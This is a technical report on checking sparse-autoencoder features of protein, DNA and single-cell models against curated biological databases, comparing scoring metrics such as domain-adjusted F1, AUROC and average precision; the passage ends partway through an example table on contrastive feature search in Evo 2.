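# Validating interpretable features of biological models against ground-truth annotations

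## Biological models, their features and the databases used to check them

Researchers train neural networks on protein sequences, DNA and measurements of gene activity, then try to work out what the networks have learned. One common method splits a network's internal activity into thousands of simpler components, called features. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as a stretch of protein that folds around a zinc ion. Curators have spent decades recording what particular stretches of sequence are and do, which gives researchers an unusual way to check what a feature represents. They validate a feature by comparing where it is active with where curators have recorded a known property.

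Machine learning researchers call labels of this kind "ground truth". Biological records only partly fit the term, because they are incomplete and many are themselves predictions.

### What the models take in and predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and a protein language model processes it as a string of letters, one per residue. Most feature studies examine the model ESM-2. According to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026), ESM-2's training hides about 15% of the residues in each sequence, and the model predicts them from the rest. The training data contain no labels for structure or function, but to predict the hidden residues well, the model has to learn patterns that structure and function produce in sequences, such as a position that almost never varies within a family of enzymes. *InterPLM*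 (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein language models mainly store such evolutionary patterns, including pairs of positions that change together, and learn little of the underlying physics.

DNA models take sequences of the four bases A, C, G and T as input. Some are language models, such as Evo 2 from the Arc Institute, which predicts the next base in a genome. Others are trained on experimental data. BPNet, for example, takes a stretch of DNA and predicts the signal of a ChIP-seq experiment, which maps where a chosen protein binds along the genome.

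Single-cell models take a gene-expression profile as input instead of a sequence. The profile lists how much RNA each gene produces in a single cell. Geneformer converts the profile into a ranking of genes and is trained to predict hidden genes in it, while scGPT is trained to predict hidden expression values. Each input position is a gene, so the labels used to check a feature have to be properties of genes, such as pathway membership.

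### From activations to features

Each layer of a network produces a vector, its activation **x**, at every input position. In the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, this vector has 320 coordinates, called neurons, for each residue. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

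A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates the activation as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **b** is a constant vector, each **d**ᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, and fᵢ(**x**) is the activation of feature i, a number that is zero or positive. In the basic design the SAE computes each fᵢ as a weighted sum of the coordinates of **x** plus an offset, and sets negative results to zero. Its training minimises

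$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x̂** is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activation, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. Setlur and colleagues use 10,240 features for the 320 coordinates of ESM-2, and a typical feature is active on about 1% of the residues in a protein. Other designs drop the activation penalty and keep only the largest activations.

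One can test an SAE's copy of a layer's activations by putting it back into the model. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) did this in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, using the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, whose activations feed the structure predictor ESMFold. On 17 test proteins, ESMFold's predicted backbones were on average 2.9 ångströms from the experimental structures when it received only ESM-2's final layer, 3.2 when it received the SAE's copy of that layer, and 15.1 when it received nothing from ESM-2.

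Even when the reconstruction is accurate, training does not give features a meaning, because neither term of the loss refers to biology. It produces a numbered direction, such as feature 1503, and a list of the residues on which that direction is active. Someone then has to find out what those residues have in common. For feature 1503, Simon and Zou could do this by comparing the residues with a database. Nearly all of them belong to the barrel-shaped part of one group of bacterial membrane receptors.

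### Where the labels come from

Most protein studies use **Swiss-Prot**, the manually reviewed part of UniProtKB, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. For example, its entry P17612 describes the catalytic subunit of human protein kinase A, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. The entry places a protein kinase domain at residues 44–298 and an active site at residue 167. UniProt calls each of these records a "feature", but this report uses "annotation" to avoid confusion with the features of an SAE. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) list 576,073 entries with 5.9 million such positional annotations. Some types are much more common than others, with 1,332,180 annotations for binding sites but only 31,105 for zinc fingers, the latter in 13,297 entries.

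Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, made up less than 0.3% of the 203 million entries in release 2026_01 (UniProt, 2026). The total had fallen from about 246 million in 2024, probably because of a policy change. UniProt (2025) had announced that from release 2026_01 the unreviewed part would keep mainly sequences from reference proteomes, the protein sets of selected genomes.

A protein marked "reviewed" has not necessarily been studied in an experiment. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot* page describes the contents as a combination of experimental results, computed features and scientific conclusions. Some annotations come from rules that copy a label from one protein to its relatives, and *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites* mentions 1,421 such rules in one collection.

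**Pfam and InterPro** classify protein sequences into families, which are groups of proteins with a common ancestor, and into domains, which are units that recur in different proteins. Both use signatures, which are statistical models or patterns that curators build from known members and run against new sequences. Pfam is one collection of signatures, and InterPro merges it with a dozen others. For example, InterPro joins four signatures that describe the CUB domain, Pfam's PF00431 and three from other databases, in the single entry IPR000859 (Blum, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024, *InterPro*). A record for one protein consists of the entry number and the first and last residues of the match.

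InterPro version 101.0, which Blum and colleagues describe, had 45,899 entries, and Pfam alone contributed 21,979 signatures. The collection has since grown, and EMBL-EBI's *Release notes* (2026) list 2,835 additions for version 109.0 in June 2026. Between versions 99.0 and 101.0, InterPro created 3,887 entries with names and descriptions written by a language model, which it marks as such until a curator has reviewed them. These entries use ordinary signatures, so the generated text doesn't make their match positions less reliable, but their names may be less reliable.

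**The Gene Ontology (GO)** is a controlled vocabulary of roughly 40,000 terms for what gene products do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they act. An annotation links a gene product to a term and carries an evidence code. For example, one annotation links protein kinase A (P17612) to GO:0004691 (cAMP-dependent protein kinase activity) with the code IDA, "inferred from direct assay", which means that an experiment supports the link. IMP, for a mutant phenotype, is also an experimental code. ISS marks a curator's inference from sequence similarity, and IEA marks an electronic annotation that no curator checked individually. Many electronic annotations come through InterPro, whose curators attach GO terms to an entry and so to every protein that matches it. Swiss-Prot has 3.1 million links to GO, but a validator who keeps only those with experimental codes will have far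 fewer labels.

The terms form a hierarchy in which one term can have several parents. A protein with cAMP-dependent protein kinase activity also has protein kinase activity, and kinase activity more generally, even if its record omits the broader terms. A scorer therefore has to add the broader terms before counting. Otherwise, it will wrongly count errors against a general kinase feature on every protein whose record names only a specific kind of kinase activity.

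**Gene-structure annotation** divides a genome into genes, and genes into exons, which remain in the finished RNA, and introns, which the cell cuts out. The main sources are Ensembl with GENCODE, and RefSeq at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Each lists around 20,000 human protein-coding genes. The files have one line per element. For example, a line for an exon of PRKACA, a protein kinase A gene, gives the chromosome (19), the type ("exon"), a start and an end near position 14.1 million, the strand (minus) and the gene name. Many genes produce several transcripts, and the same base can be in an exon in one and an intron in another, so anyone scoring a feature against the annotation has to decide which transcript to use.

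**Motif collections** describe the short DNA patterns bound by transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off. A JASPAR record, such as MA0139 for the human factor CTCF, is a position frequency matrix with a row for each of the four bases and a column for each position of the binding site. If 90 of 100 observed sites had a G at some position, the column for that position would have 90 in the G row. In *JASPAR 2026*, Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) report 2,633 profiles in the main collection and 1,231 in a separate one for profiles without independent support in the literature.

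A matrix treats each position as independent of the others and ignores the site's surroundings. Both the surroundings and dependencies between positions affect binding in a living cell, so a sequence's match to a matrix is only a prediction of binding. JASPAR 2026 also contains 353 motif patterns that its curators extracted from 1,259 BPNet models. These patterns are weaker evidence than the older profiles for checking another DNA model, because agreement might show only that two neural networks learned the same quirk of the data.

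Text models have no comparable databases for most of their features. Linguists have annotated collections of text for parts of speech and the names of people and places, but no archive lists every sentence that is sarcastic or that changes the subject to avoid a question. Setlur and colleagues note that researchers commonly show the text that activates a feature most strongly to another language model and ask it for a description. Simon and Zou consider the quality of such descriptions a subjective matter. They name board games as an exception, since researchers can compare the features of a model trained on chess or Othello transcripts with the known state of the board.

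Database annotations cover most known protein sequences. Blum and colleagues found that InterPro entries matched 81.8% of the sequences in UniProtKB and covered 74% of all residues. Even with this coverage, most of a model's features can go unlabeled. The 433 Swiss-Prot concepts that Simon and Zou tested labeled fewer than 20% of the features they found in ESM-2. Simon and Zou, too, used a language model for the rest.

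### Counting agreement

Suppose a set of proteins has 10,000 residues, 100 of them in annotated zinc fingers, and a feature is active on 80 residues.

| | Annotated as zinc finger | Not annotated |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | 60 true positives | 20 false positives |
| **Feature inactive** | 40 false negatives | 9,880 true negatives |

Precision is the share of active residues that carry the label: 60/80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of labelled residues on which the feature is active: 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean,

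$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

and it is high only if both are. Protein studies often use a variant, domain-adjusted F1, whose recall counts annotated regions hit at least once. Plain accuracy would be useless here. It comes to 99.4% for this feature, and a feature that was never active would reach 99.0%.

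All these numbers depend on the threshold above which a continuous activation counts as "active". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn labelled residue has a higher activation than a randomly drawn unlabelled one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the feature in the table takes only the values on and off, its AUROC is about 0.80.

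AUROC can make a feature look better than it is when labels are rare. If the same feature were also active on 500 more residues, all outside zinc fingers, its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.10 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.18. Its AUROC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77, because 500 errors are a small share of the 9,900 unlabelled residues. Most biological labels are rare in this sense, so readers can learn little from AUROC alone about how often a feature is wrong when it is active.

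### Three meanings of "validated"

The scores above measure only whether a feature matches a label. Parsan and colleagues, for instance, found features with an F1 above 0.5 for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in the large ESM-2. Such a match is a correlation between activations and annotations, and the model's later layers might not use the feature's direction at all.

Experimenters can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature's activation. Ablation sets the activation to zero, while steering raises or lowers it. Setlur and colleagues ablated features that they had linked to the local shape of the protein backbone, and the model's predictions of which residues touch each other changed accordingly. Parsan and colleagues steered a feature that tracks how strongly residues avoid water. This increased the water-accessible surface of myoglobin's predicted structure by 31.5%,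 and steering still changed the structure noticeably when ESMFold received the correct, unaltered sequence. A change after ablation is better evidence that the model relies on a feature in normal operation than a response to steering, which shows only that the model reacts when the activation is raised or lowered.

A model can rely heavily on a pattern that exists in its training data but not in the organism, for instance because sequencing projects have favoured certain species. Interventions on the network cannot reveal this, and a database can do so only to the extent that its records rest on experiments. If a zinc-finger feature is active on a residue for which Swiss-Prot lists nothing, the curators may have missed a real zinc finger, or the sequence may merely resemble one. The confusion table counts both cases as false positives. Simon and Zou propose using such cases to fill in missing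 annotations. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but telling the two cases apart requires a measurement on the protein itself.

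## Scoring protein features against annotated sites and domains

For their InterPLM project, Simon and Zou devised a procedure for scoring the features of ESM-2 against Swiss-Prot, and several later studies of protein models have adopted it. It scores every feature against every concept on a scale from 0 to 1. A few choices in the procedure strongly affect how many features get a label. The counts quoted here come from the 2024 preprint. Where they differ from those in the later version, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, the later counts take precedence.

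### How InterPLM scores a feature

Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2. The raw activations of two features can differ widely in size, so one threshold would not suit both. To put the features on a common scale, they ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through the model, noted the highest activation mᵢ that each feature reached, and divided the feature's activations by it. They multiplied the feature's direction by the same number, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

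$$\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})}{m_i}\,\big(m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\big) = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

An activation of 0.5 then means half of that feature's maximum. The maximum can come from a single residue, so one unusual protein can distort the scale. If a feature normally peaks at 4 but reaches 20 once, its normal peaks are scaled to 0.2.

To build the labels, Simon and Zou drew 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins at random, all shorter than 1,024 residues, and converted the records into a yes-or-no label for every residue and concept. In protein kinase A, for example, residues 44–298 would get a "yes" for the protein kinase domain and all others a "no". They also recorded which residues belong to the same annotated region. They used half of the proteins as a validation set for making choices and the other half as a test set for reporting results. They kept a concept only if the validation set contained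 more than 10 regions or more than 1,500 residues of it, and they evaluated 433 concepts.

The procedure tries five thresholds for counting a feature as active (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8). At each threshold, it computes precision over residues, recall over annotated regions, and their F1 score. It keeps the highest F1 score for each pair of feature and concept.

For one layer this comes to 10,240 × 433 × 5, or about 22 million, scores. Some will be high by luck, particularly for concepts with only a dozen regions. Simon and Zou therefore picked the feature with the highest F1 for each concept on the 25,000 validation proteins and reported its F1 on the 25,000 test proteins. They also counted how many of the feature-concept pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on the validation set stayed above 0.5 on the test set. The split protects against lucky picks, but because it is random, related proteins can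 land in both sets, so the test scores don't show that a feature works on unfamiliar protein families.

They also used this score to choose which SAEs to study. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different learning rates and sparsity penalties. They scored these on a fifth of the validation set, using the 135 concepts that were common enough there, and kept the SAE whose best features had the highest average F1. The results therefore describe SAEs chosen for their agreement with Swiss-Prot, and might show fewer matched concepts if the SAEs had been chosen for accurate reconstruction.

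### Features compared with neurons

Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a concept, and the features covered 143 concepts. Under the same procedure, at most 46 ESM-2 neurons per layer matched a concept, and the neurons covered 15 concepts. SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched no biological concepts.

Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference, because a layer has 10,240 features but only 320 neurons. Those counts are 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The concept counts are a better comparison, since both used the same 433 concepts, of which features covered 33% and neurons 3%. Even this comparison favors features, because there are 32 times as many candidates for each concept's best match.

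The preprint is also unclear about what the number 2,548 counts. A figure caption describes it as a number of features, while the methods section describes counting pairs of a feature and a concept. These counts differ when one feature matches several concepts. For example, a feature for RING-type zinc fingers might match both "RING-type" and the pooled category for all zinc fingers. Fewer than 20% of features overall are labelled, which is consistent with 2,548 only if the number counts pairs or if the layer in question has a much higher share of labelled features than average.

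The scaling puts neurons at a further disadvantage. Neurons take negative as well as positive values, and Simon and Zou mapped each neuron's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. For all five thresholds, only values above the threshold count, so a neuron that marks a concept with an unusually low value gets no credit.

The advantage of features over neurons nearly disappears in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Its trunk processes the sequence, and a separate diffusion module generates the coordinates of the atoms. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of score to both parts. In the trunk, the best feature for a concept beat the best neuron by only about 0.03 in F1, and in the diffusion module it scored about 0.01 lower than the best neuron. The SAEs had 2,048 features and the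 list of concepts was short, so the result does not contradict Simon and Zou's. But it does mean that a large gap can't be assumed for a new model without measuring it.

### Why recall counts regions

The InterPLM score calculates recall in an unusual way, which Simon and Zou explain using feature 7653. This feature is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Their test set contained 45 of these enzymes, and the feature was active at both positions in every one and nowhere else, so its precision was 1.0.

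Its recall over residues was 0.011. The feature found 2 × 45 = 90 labelled residues, and a recall of 0.011 implies about 8,200 labelled residues in total, or some 180 per enzyme. The ordinary F1 is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

By this measure a perfect detector of tyrosine recombinases looks useless, because it marks two positions and the curators marked the whole domain. Simon and Zou therefore left precision as it was and redefined recall:

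$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active residues that carry the label}}{\text{all active residues}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated regions with at least one active residue}}{\text{all annotated regions}}$$

Feature 7653 is active in all 45 domains, so its recall becomes 1.0 and its domain-adjusted F1 is also 1.0.

Suppose the test set contains 100 domains of 200 residues each. A feature is active on 3 residues in each of 80 of these domains, and on 60 residues outside any such domain.

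| | Recall over residues | Recall over regions |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 240/300 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| **Recall** | 240/20,000 = 0.012 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| **F1** | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Nobody could use this feature to find where the domain begins and ends, so the score of 0.02 is correct, but the score of 0.80 shows that the feature is a fairly good sign that the domain is present.

### Weaknesses of the mixed score

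One active residue per region is enough for full recall, but precision counts every active residue, so the score depends on how widely a feature is active even when its errors stay the same. In the table below, the hypothetical feature always detects the same 80 domains and has the same 60 false positives.

| Active residues per domain found | Precision | Recall over regions | Domain-adjusted F1 | Residue F1 |
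|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Each additional residue inside a domain raises precision without changing recall. An ordinary F1 measures the overlap between two sets of residues, but the mixed score has no such simple meaning because its precision and recall count different things. Precision also doesn't reflect how false positives are spread across proteins. Sixty false positives in one unusual protein lower it as much as one in each of sixty proteins, although the second pattern is much worse for someone trying to find proteins with the domain.

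Long regions are easy to hit by accident. A feature that is active on a random share q of residues hits a region of L residues with probability

$$1-(1-q)^L$$

With q = 1% and L = 200, this gives a random feature a recall of 87%. For rare concepts, low precision still keeps the F1 low. If the domain makes up 1% of all residues, the random feature's F1 is about 0.02. Precision is less of a safeguard for common labels. A feature that is active everywhere has full recall and a precision equal to the label's share p of all residues, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p), which exceeds 0.5 when the label covers more than a third of residues. In the 97 test proteins that Jedryszek and colleagues used for steering, an average of 46% of a protein was helix, so a feature active everywhere would score about 0.63 for "helix".

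An active site is often a single residue, in which case the domain-adjusted F1 is the same as an ordinary F1, because the region and the residue are identical, and near misses get no credit. Simon and Zou describe a feature for sugar-transferring enzymes that activates right next to annotated binding residues. Such a feature scores zero against a binding-site label, while a feature that activates fifty residues from the centre of a domain may still get full credit. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore a much stricter standard for sites than for domains.

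The cutoff of 0.5 is lenient. A feature with full recall passes it with a precision of just over one third, so almost two thirds of its active residues may lie outside the labelled regions. Feature 1503, Simon and Zou's detector of one group of bacterial membrane receptors, scores 0.998. Two other features with the same label score 0.793 and 0.611. They also pass the cutoff, but the label is too narrow for them because they respond to barrel-shaped proteins more generally.

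A label can also be too broad. Setlur and colleagues found four features that matched the same InterPro entry, a domain shared by histidine kinases and the heat-shock protein HSP90. On one human protein, each feature was active on a different part of the domain. They could tell apart 78% of the features that shared a label at layer 4 by comparing which aspects of the local backbone shape best predicted each feature's activity. Domain-adjusted F1 does not reflect these differences because it counts a hit anywhere in the domain equally.

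Validators can avoid much of this confusion by separately reporting precision, recall over regions, recall over residues, and the typical number of active residues per region. The procedure already has the data needed to compute all four.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on the metric. Suppose the invented feature is active above 0.8 on the residues already described, which are 3 in each of 80 domains and 60 outside the domains. Above 0.15, it is active on 100 residues in each of 90 domains and on 6,000 outside. The lower threshold gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.90 over regions and 0.45 over residues.

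| Threshold | Domain-adjusted F1 | Residue F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

A scorer who uses domain-adjusted F1 will choose a threshold of 0.8 and describe the feature as a detector of a few key positions, while one who uses residue F1 will choose 0.15 and describe it as a rough map of the whole domain. Both descriptions are accurate for their own range of activations. The label should therefore include the threshold, because people who treat every non-zero activation as a sign of the domain will get more false positives than the published score suggests.

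Studies differ in the thresholds they try. *ProtSAE* (2025) follows InterPLM's approach but searches eight values between 0 and 0.8, half of them between 0.05 and 0.2. Jedryszek and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of the scores, so a single extreme maximum doesn't distort them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) screens features with a single cutoff, 0.6 of the global maximum. Its benchmark has only 15 concepts, three of which are secondary-structure classes that a program assigns to every residue. Adding thresholds to a search can raise but not lower the best score on the proteins used to choose the threshold, so counts of matched concepts from these studies aren't directly comparable.

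Choosing the best of many features and thresholds creates a "winner's curse", in which the winner's score is partly luck and tends to fall on new data. The problem is worst for rare concepts. Jedryszek and colleagues picked and scored single features on the same proteins, and some of these features outscored a classifier trained on the full activations and tested on other proteins. This happened mainly for rare concepts on which the classifier correctly scored near zero. To correct for this selection bias, they shifted the labels along each protein, repeated the whole selection and subtracted the resulting F1.

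A held-out test set, as in InterPLM, removes the inflation, but the score is still uncertain. If a concept has 12 regions in the test set, a single region changes recall by 0.08. Residues from the same protein are not independent, so error bars should be calculated with the protein as the unit. Jedryszek and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of whole proteins with replacement, kept the threshold fixed, and recomputed the F1 each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

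### Other measures and the questions they answer

Average precision, also called the area under the precision–recall curve, needs no threshold. The scorer ranks all residues from highest to lowest activation, computes the precision down to each labelled residue, and averages these values. A random ranking scores about as high as the label's share of all residues, so a score of 0.3 is far above chance for a label that covers 1% of residues but no better than chance for one that covers 30%.

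Setlur and colleagues used average precision in the opposite direction, training a classifier to predict where a feature would be active from the local shape of the backbone. Because features are active on so few residues, a random classifier would score about 0.01. At layer 4, 92.8% of features had a statistically significant link to shape, but 82% of those features had an average precision below 0.3, and only 6% were above 0.6. The same dictionary could therefore be described as nine tenths or less than a fifth "explained by geometry", depending on whether the criterion is significance or average precision. Chance levels also matter in their tests on whole proteins. When they scored only whether a feature was active anywhere in a protein, shuffled labels gave a median F1 of about 0.5, the value that InterPLM uses as its cutoff for residues.

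A feature can have a high AUROC for an annotated site without showing where the site is within a protein. In a set of 1,000 proteins of 400 residues each, suppose 50 are kinases with one active-site residue each, and a feature is equally active on every residue of every kinase. Its AUROC for "kinase active site" is 0.975, because nearly all unlabelled residues are in other proteins, where the feature is inactive. Comparing labelled and unlabelled residues only within the same protein lowers the AUROC to 0.5, because the feature does not distinguish the active site from the rest of the kinase. Jedryszek and colleagues used this within-protein comparison in one of their control analyses.

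| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residue F1 | Does the feature mark the same residues as the curators? | Near zero for features that mark a few positions in a long domain |
| Domain-adjusted F1 | Is the feature active somewhere in most annotated regions and rarely elsewhere? | Ignores how much of each region the feature covers |
| AUROC | Do labelled residues tend to have higher activations than unlabelled ones? | Stays high despite many false positives if the label is rare |
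| Average precision | Do the strongest activations fall on labelled residues? | Its chance level differs from concept to concept |
| Best feature per concept | Does the SAE have a feature for this concept? | Rises with the number of features available |
| Share of features labelled | How much of the dictionary can the database describe? | Many features can match one common label |

The measures in the last two rows each summarise a whole SAE, and they can lead to different conclusions. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, reports both for its SAEs. Using labels from 100,000 proteins, including 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, it labelled 13.7% of the features in one version of the model, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain and are active on a few residues of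 each member. An SAE trained on the model's input, which comes from a protein language model called ESM-C, had more labelled features in total, but most of these also detected families. Training the model to fold proteins added features for individual sites. Someone who wants to locate active sites would learn more from the number of active-site concepts covered than from the total share of labelled features.

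A model may encode a concept even if its best single feature scores low, since the information may be spread over several features. Jedryszek and colleagues compared single features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples that can use the whole activation. For strands, the extended stretches that form sheets in a protein, the best feature in the trunk had an F1 of 0.51 and the probe 0.82. For helices, the scores were 0.73 and 0.85. A probe that could combine all SAE features recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1 in the trunk, so the SAE had preserved nearly all of the information. A probe is therefore the better detector for a concept that already has labels. The SAE learns its directions without labels, and single-feature scores help to find out what each one represents.

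### Larger models and other SAE designs

InterPLM has a review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints. One of the reviewers' main questions was why Simon and Zou studied only the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. The reviewers cited evidence that ESM-2 models improve up to 150 million parameters and then get worse on some practical tasks.

Parsan and colleagues partly answered this question by applying the InterPLM score to the 8-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions, using 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and about 31 million residues. For each model they trained two kinds of SAE with 20,480 features. A TopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations, here 100 per residue on average. A Matryoshka SAE also limits the number of active features, but it divides the dictionary into nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This is meant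 to put general features early in the dictionary and specific ones later.

| Model and SAE | Concepts matched (of 476) | Feature–concept pairs | Domains matched (of 256) | Motifs matched (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 | 193 | 6 |
| 3 billion, TopK | 233 | 2,461 | 195 | 5 |
| 8 million, Matryoshka | 72 | 287 | 50 | 2 |
| 8 million, TopK | 95 | 844 | 72 | 3 |

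The larger model had the better feature for about 400 concepts, by an average of 0.25 in F1. The type of SAE made almost no difference in the larger model. In the smaller model, TopK produced nearly three times as many matching pairs as Matryoshka but matched only a third more concepts, so most of the extra pairs were additional features for concepts that already had one.

Model size may not explain the whole gap. Activations have 320 coordinates in the small model and 2,560 in the large one, but the SAEs for both used 100 active features per residue. Relative to activation size, the sparsity constraint was much weaker for the small model, which could have made its features less specific. Simon and Zou's results also suggest that the SAE matters. On the same small model, they matched 143 of 433 concepts, or 33%, while Parsan and colleagues matched 15% to 20% of theirs. Part of this difference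 may arise because Simon and Zou counted concepts matched in any of the six layers. They also chose the best of 20 SAEs per layer using the same score, which probably raised their match rate.

Domains make up 54% of the 476 concepts but 83% of those that the larger model's Matryoshka SAE matched. The SAE matched three quarters of the domains but only 6 of the 37 motifs, which are much shorter. The model may represent domains better, or the score may be biased towards them because long regions are easier to hit. Comparing each result with the score of a randomly placed feature would help distinguish these explanations. Adding residue F1 would not settle the question, because it penalises long regions.

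Parsan and colleagues also caution that they studied only two model sizes, so they can't tell whether the gains level off. They add that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features depending on their random starting values, and we can't tell from a single SAE how much the count would vary. Small differences, such as 2,677 against 2,461 pairs, are therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the training with several starting values.

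### What else the public reviewers objected to

The PREreview reviewers welcomed the comparisons with neurons and with randomised embeddings, and did not criticise the F1 score itself. They asked whether BLAST, a standard search for similar sequences, would have found the labels that Simon and Zou proposed for unannotated proteins. The same question applies to the scores, since a feature with an F1 of 0.9 may do no better than a sequence search. The reviewers also asked why the detailed examples came from layer 4, since more features pass the cutoff in layer 5 and they could find no explicit reason for the choice.

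They asked how stable a feature's activation is when the sequence varies, and whether a feature linked to a binding site behaves differently in related proteins that have lost the function. Domain-adjusted F1 for a domain label can't answer this, because a protein that no longer catalyses a reaction can keep its overall fold and domain annotation, and the metric counts activation anywhere in that domain as correct. Testing this would require comparing the feature's activation at the functional residues in working and non-working relatives of the same protein.

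## Scoring DNA-model features against genome annotation

A DNA model has activations at every base, so its features can be tested in much the same way as protein features, with genes, exons and binding sites in place of Swiss-Prot domains. Genome labels vary much more in length, though. A human intron can run for thousands of bases, while the splice site at its end is a boundary between two bases. Genes also overlap and lie on both strands of the DNA. An F1 score for a DNA feature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the label is and exactly which bases carry it.

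### Common labels, rare labels and two strands

The table compares three features on an invented gene with ten exons of 150 bases and nine introns of 3,000 bases. Introns make up 95% of the gene's 28,500 bases. It has 18 splice sites, and the scorer marks each with one base.

| Feature | F1 for "intron" | F1 for "splice site" |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on 20 bases after each intron starts and off 20 bases after it ends | 0.99 | 0, if the points where it turns on and off serve as predictions |
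| Active on every base | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| Active at all 18 splice sites and on 0.1% of other bases | below 0.01 | 0.56 |

The first feature scores 0.97 on introns but gets every splice site wrong. The intron score means little, because a feature that is always active scores nearly as well. Splice sites are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than hits. The third feature finds all 18 splice sites and is wrong on only one in a thousand other bases, but that still gives 28 false positives.

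Domain-adjusted F1 works especially badly for introns, which are long enough to be hit by chance. A feature active on a random 0.1% of bases has a 95% chance of hitting a 3,000-base intron. In a gene where introns make up about 95% of the bases, the feature's precision is also about 0.95, so its F1 is about 0.95.

*MIMIC* (2026), which describes a model trained on several kinds of biomolecular data, reports that about 99.85% of bases are not splice sites, so it evaluates splice-site predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve. At that frequency, a feature that finds every splice site but wrongly marks 1% of other bases has an AUROC of 0.995 but a precision of 0.13.

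*MIMIC* builds its gene-level test from the splice junctions of all of a gene's overlapping transcripts. This avoids penalising a model for finding a real but uncommon junction, but it gives rarely used junctions the same weight as those that cells always use.

Strand matters because a model that reads one strand encounters genes on the other strand backwards and with complementary bases. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) reports separate features for genes on the plus and minus strands of *E. coli*. If half of the genes lie on each strand, a perfect detector of plus-strand genes has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 against the label "gene". Scoring it against plus-strand genes alone would raise its F1 to 1.

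### Contrastive feature search

Simon and Zou's procedure for proteins scores every feature against every concept. Brixi and colleagues instead started from concepts they expected a DNA model to learn and looked for a matching feature, a method they call contrastive feature search. Their main SAE has 32,768 features for the 4,096 coordinates of layer 26 in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, with an average of 64 features active per base. Half of the SAE's training data came from bacteria and archaea and half from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Layer 26 was chosen partly because it had the most interesting biological features on an initial inspection, according to *Interpreting Evo 2*, a post by Goodfire, the company that worked on the SAEs.

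The basic search has four steps:

1. Run annotated DNA through the model and the SAE, which gives a vector of 32,768 feature activations at each base.
2. Average these vectors over the bases inside the concept, and separately over those outside it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Keep the features with the largest differences and test them by F1.

For a set C of bases that carry the label, the difference for feature i is

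$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} f_i(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\bar{C}|}\sum_{p \notin C} f_i(p)$$

where fᵢ(p) is the feature's activation at base p and C̄ contains the remaining bases. Some invented numbers for a search for coding sequence, the part of a gene that specifies a protein, make the purpose of the subtraction clear.

| What the feature responds to | Mean inside coding sequence | Mean outside | Difference |
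|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA of any kind | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Coding sequence | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
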